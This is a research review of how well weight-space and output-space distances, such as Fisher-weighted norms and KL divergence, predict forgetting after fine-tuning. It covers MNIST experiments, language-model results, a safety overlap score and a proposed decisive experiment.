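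$Q$ is supposed to combine size and direction in the correct proportion, but it is right on only 30 of the 45 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Most of its errors come from overestimating the damage from long changes relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This would be expected if the quadratic formula exaggerates the effect of long steps, as Watts and colleagues found for the Hessian. The diagonal approximation and the use of observed labels could also contribute, and we can't separate these causes using the published numbers.

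Weighting looks better when the weight changes have similar lengths. For the invented digit functions, the largest squared norm in each model is at most 1.42 times the smallest. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage and had the highest $Q$ in all three models, and it had the highest $R$ in two. But $Q$ hardly reflects how much worse the damage was. In the 4B model, ordinary fine-tuning had a $Q$ only 5 per cent higher than mixed distillation at a rate of 0.3, but it lowered accuracy by 66.0 points, compared with 3.4 for mixed distillation.

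The kind of damage may explain part of this gap. *MIXSD* sorts the wrong answers that the 1.7B model gave on a general-knowledge benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of invented facts. About 51 per cent contained names from the invented world, another 48 per cent were short template answers with no reasoning, and only 0.4 per cent were coherent attempts that reached the wrong conclusion. The model had learned to answer everything in the style of its training data, and a habit like that can make a benchmark score collapse. Accuracy also can't fall below zero. The 1.7B model started at an average of 56.5 per cent, so after it lost 53.3 points on the digit functions, its score could barely fall further, however much more the weights moved.

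The converged runs don't support an $R$ of 1 as a threshold for forgetting, although *MIXSD* describes values above 1 as a sign that forgetting is more likely. In the 1.7B model, only one of the twelve runs has an $R$ above 1, but five of the twelve lost more than 40 points. In the 8B model, the run using mixed distillation on SimpleQA at a rate of 0.5 has an $R$ of 1.48 but lost only 2.2 points.

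### Weight distances and output distances on MNIST

Shenfeld and colleagues compared many possible predictors of forgetting in a network small enough to train thousands of times. They first trained it on two tasks together, using 500 images for each. One task was to recognise items of clothing, and the other was to give a handwritten digit any label of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much it forgot the clothing task.

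Because the parity task has many perfect solutions, different training methods can reach the same accuracy with different outputs. The experiment used reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and supervised training on three sets of labels. Each method was run with 15 learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001, two schedules, and one or two passes through the data. This gave about 500 models per method, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

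For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and recorded the share of the variance it explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
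| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L2 change in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 change in activations | 0.52 |
| L1 norm of the weight change | 0.34 |

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It uses no data and doesn't weight parameters by importance, but it did exactly as well as the Fisher-weighted norm. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, did much worse. The table has no plain L2 norm, so we can't tell whether the gap of 0.24 between the Fisher-weighted L2 norm and the L1 norm comes from the weighting, from squaring the changes, or from both.

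KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than the Fisher-weighted distance, although it was measured on data that seem less suitable. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happened, but measured all the output distances, including KL divergence, on inputs from the new one. KL divergence probably did well partly because both tasks use the same ten output labels and nearly all the same weights, so a large change to the answers about digits is likely to disturb the answers about clothes. In a large language model, a new task might share much less with the abilities at risk.

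The learning rates also varied by a factor of more than 300, so many of the weight changes may have been too large for a Fisher matrix estimated at the starting weights to describe accurately. The network has over half a million weights, and a full Fisher matrix would have almost $3\times10^{11}$ entries, so the experiment probably used a diagonal one. With a better approximation, the Fisher-weighted norm might have scored higher than 0.58.

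In this experiment, KL divergence also has support from an intervention, which the weighted distance lacks. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over the correct labels closest in KL divergence to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on labels drawn from these distributions balanced learning and forgetting better than any other method in the experiment, including reinforcement learning. Deliberately reducing the divergence therefore reduced forgetting, as the correlation predicted. However, the new labels may also have made the weight change smaller or turned it away from important directions, so a weighted distance could also explain the result.

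They also compared individual training steps with the gradient of the loss on clothes. Steps that changed the KL divergence more tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothes. This is consistent with a quadratic formula. If the original weights are at a minimum of that loss, the gradient starts at zero, and any gradient at later steps comes from the curvature.

### Attempts to repeat the KL result

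The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is less clear in larger models. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned language models on two collections of whole documents, one of 5,000 synthetic news articles that contradict the models' prior knowledge and one of 3,226 biomedical documents. They correlated the KL divergence per token on the training documents with the loss of accuracy on two benchmarks.

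| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

More divergence went with more forgetting in all four cases with news articles, but the correlation was negative in three of the four cases with biomedical documents. Each figure comes from only six fine-tunes, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of these reaches it. Fine-tuning on the biomedical documents also did less damage, so there was less forgetting to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama on them left its instruction-following score unchanged.

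These results are too noisy to refute the MNIST findings, but they give no reason to expect a figure near 96 per cent in a language model.

Another result in the same paper is more informative about what fine-tuning damages. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles, Qwen2.5 7B lost 25.4 points in mathematics, 14.9 in following instructions and 9.2 in coding. Its scores on three benchmarks of reasoning and science questions rose or fell by less than 2 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues noticed that the damaged abilities were the ones the model had gained in post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between gains from post-training and losses from fine-tuning was 0.83 for this model, and 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for three others.

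A weight change has only one raw norm, so the norm can't explain why mathematics suffered and science questions did not. A Fisher-weighted distance could in principle, because one can compute a separate $Q$ from reference data for each ability. This may be the most promising use of weighting in studies of forgetting, but *MIXSD* did not test it, because it pooled its five benchmarks into one Fisher estimate and one average loss. The uneven damage also suggests a simple unweighted alternative. If fine-tuning moves a model back towards its state before post-training, the part of the weight change that points towards that earlier checkpoint might predict the damage.

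Some changes were improvements, and a distance does not distinguish improvements from declines. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the news articles raised its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the 56.5 the model scored before post-training.

### An overlap score for safety

Besides developing their fourth-power theory, Springer and colleagues tested a weighted distance on one ability, refusing harmful requests. They call this distance the overlap score and compute it separately for each weight matrix.

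Suppose the weight change in one matrix, written as a single long vector, is $\Delta w$, and the gradients from 100 safe answers are $g_1,\dots,g_{100}$. A random matrix $P$, with entries of plus or minus a constant, compresses every vector to $k=4{,}096$ numbers. The Fisher matrix of the compressed gradients gives the score

$$s=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\big((Pg_n)^\top(P\Delta w)\big)^2$$

Without the compression, this would be $Q$ for that matrix, computed with the empirical Fisher and including all the interactions between its weights. The steeply falling eigenvalues are those of the compressed Fisher matrices, and they fall so steeply partly because the sample is small.

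The team fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. Three were benign: summaries of conversations, and 100 random examples each from Alpaca (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Three looked benign or less obviously harmful: the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were most like those of harmful data, risky financial advice, and bad medical advice. The seventh was openly harmful. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

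| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
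| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When training changed all the weights, the overlap score was much higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets than for the three benign ones. This test is fairer than the one in *MIXSD* in one respect, because the safe answers used to compute the Fisher matrix came from a different collection than the harmful requests.

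The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. They made Llama almost as harmful as the financial advice did, but their overlap score didn't stand out from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the variety of the Alpaca examples or noise from the random compression may be responsible. Among the benign datasets, the mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, compared with 3.78 for the financial advice, so a low overlap score didn't mean that a fine-tune was safe.

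With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness, even though Llama's harmfulness varied widely across the fine-tunes, from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues attribute this to LoRA introducing new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original weights less relevant. They also suspect that LoRA strengthens the curvature effects in their theory, which the score doesn't measure.

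### Whether the overlap score measures direction

The overlap score grows with the square of the length of the weight change, but the main comparison doesn't divide by that length or match it across datasets. A dataset that moved the weights further would therefore tend to score higher even if its direction were no more dangerous. The compression is a random projection, so it adds about $\mathrm{tr}(F)\,\|\Delta w\|^2/k$ to the score, which makes this problem worse.

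This multiple of the squared raw norm is larger than $Q$ unless the typical cosine between the weight change and a safe-answer gradient exceeds $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. In a matrix with 10 million weights, a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 1/3,200. A weight change 20 times as well aligned with the gradients as a random one would have an alignment ratio of about 400, but its typical cosine would be only about 1/160, so the score would still mostly measure its length.

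The financial and medical advice may have been aligned strongly enough to pass this threshold. Both train a model to give harmful answers, so their gradients should directly oppose those of safe answers. But the length of the weight changes could also explain the results. The selected Alpaca dataset has only 100 examples, as do two of the three benign datasets. If these three 100-example datasets moved the weights about equally far, a score that mostly measured length would fail to distinguish them, as happened here. This explanation is a guess, but dividing each score by the squared norm of its weight change would be an easy check.

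One can also avoid the compression, because the score depends on the gradients only through the inner products $g_n^\top\Delta w$. After fine-tuning, $\Delta w$ is known, so a program can compute each gradient, take its inner product with $\Delta w$ and discard the gradient. Compression is still useful for finding eigenvalues or for storing gradients before $\Delta w$ is known.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the fine-tuning data and a stored Fisher matrix. But as they define it, the score also needs the weight change, so it can be computed only after fine-tuning. It could still replace a safety evaluation, but running 520 requests through a finished model takes little compute compared with training it.

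### Which disagreements are real

*MIXSD* found that $R$ predicted forgetting well, while Shenfeld and colleagues found in the MNIST experiment that a Fisher-weighted norm predicted it only moderately. The apparent conflict comes mostly from comparing a distance with a ratio, $R$, that ignores the length of the weight change. The recovered values of $Q$ suggest that the distance was a moderate predictor at best in the Qwen3 models too.

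The papers' wording also exaggerates the difference between their results. *MIXSD* calls the relationship between $R$ and forgetting strong, but the squared correlations show that $R$ explained 31, 67 and 32 per cent of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship with weight changes weak, but the Fisher-weighted norm explained 58 per cent. A quadratic fit in a small network and a straight-line fit across three tasks in a language model aren't on the same scale, so neither number supports a strong conclusion.

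The success of the overlap score is also compatible with the weak results for $Q$ in the Qwen3 models. Within each part of their experiment, Springer and colleagues varied the data but kept the type of training the same, whereas *MIXSD* compared training methods that moved the weights by very different distances. The safety experiment also had reference data for the one ability it tested, and some of its datasets trained the model directly against that ability.

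Other disagreements can't be explained this way. In *MIXSD*, the squared norm correctly predicted 17 of the 18 comparisons between on-policy and mixed distillation, while $R$ correctly predicted 3. Both measures used the same weight changes and were tested against the same benchmarks, so direction alone is not a sufficient predictor. In the safety experiment, the same score computed from the same safe answers worked for full fine-tuning and failed for LoRA. A useful distance between two sets of weights shouldn't depend on the method that produced the second set. Either the score measured something specific to full fine-tuning, such as length, or the Fisher matrix at the starting weights is a worse guide to LoRA changes.

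It is still unclear whether KL divergence on the new task is a reliable predictor. The MNIST result is very strong, but the language-model results range from Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it explains 71 per cent of the variance to correlations with the wrong sign.

### An experiment that could decide

The weight changes in existing fine-tunes differ in both length and direction, and rescaling can separate the two. Researchers could take a set of fine-tunes of one model, multiply each weight change by its own constant so that they all have the same raw norm, add them to the original weights, and measure the damage. They could then repeat this with constants that give all the changes the same $Q$. If $Q$ is the better measure of harmful change, the damage should vary less among models with equal $Q$ than among models with equal norm. For a fair comparison, the average damage should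 be about the same in both sets, since damage varies less when there is less of it.

This test only works if the fine-tunes differ enough in $R$. For the four 4B runs on invented facts, matching on-policy distillation to ordinary fine-tuning means shrinking its weight change by a factor of 3.5 to equalize the norm, or 3.2 to equalize $Q$. The two scaled-down models would be so similar that they would hardly differ in damage. The exact $Q$, computed from the variance formula given earlier, should separate the fine-tunes better than a diagonal estimate does. Varying the tasks as well as the training methods would also help.

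A researcher could test which information predicts damage by comparing each real weight change with two artificial versions. The first gives every entry a random sign, which preserves the raw norm and the diagonal version of $Q$ but destroys any coordination between weights. The second also shuffles the entries within each matrix, which destroys the match between large changes and important weights and preserves only the norm of each matrix. If the first version does more damage than the second, diagonal importance predicts something that the norm doesn't. If the real change does far more damage than both, the most important information is in the interactions between weights, which the diagonal discards. The artificial changes may do too little damage to measure at their original size, in which case the researcher would need to scale up all three versions by the same factor.

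The rest of the design should avoid the weaknesses of the published tests:

- The base model should have public pretraining data. The texts used to compute the Fisher should not come from the benchmarks that measure damage.
- Each ability should have its own reference texts and its own $Q$, so that the experiment can test whether $Q$ predicts which abilities suffer.
- The comparison should include the plain L2 norm, the norm of each layer's change relative to its weights, $Q$, its diagonal version, $R$, and KL divergence on both old and new data.
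- Damage should include the rise in loss on held-out text as well as the fall in accuracy, with a separate count of answers that fail only because of their format.
- Training should use 32-bit weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 16-bit training made the changes from reinforcement learning look sparse, because small updates vanished in rounding.

The number of independent runs matters more than the number of checkpoints. With 40 runs, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.35 to 0.77, which is too wide to separate most of the predictors discussed here. With 150 runs, it is about 0.49 to 0.69. Researchers should also fit each predictor on some of the tasks and test it on the others, because anyone who uses a distance to predict forgetting will apply it to a task whose damage is still unknown.
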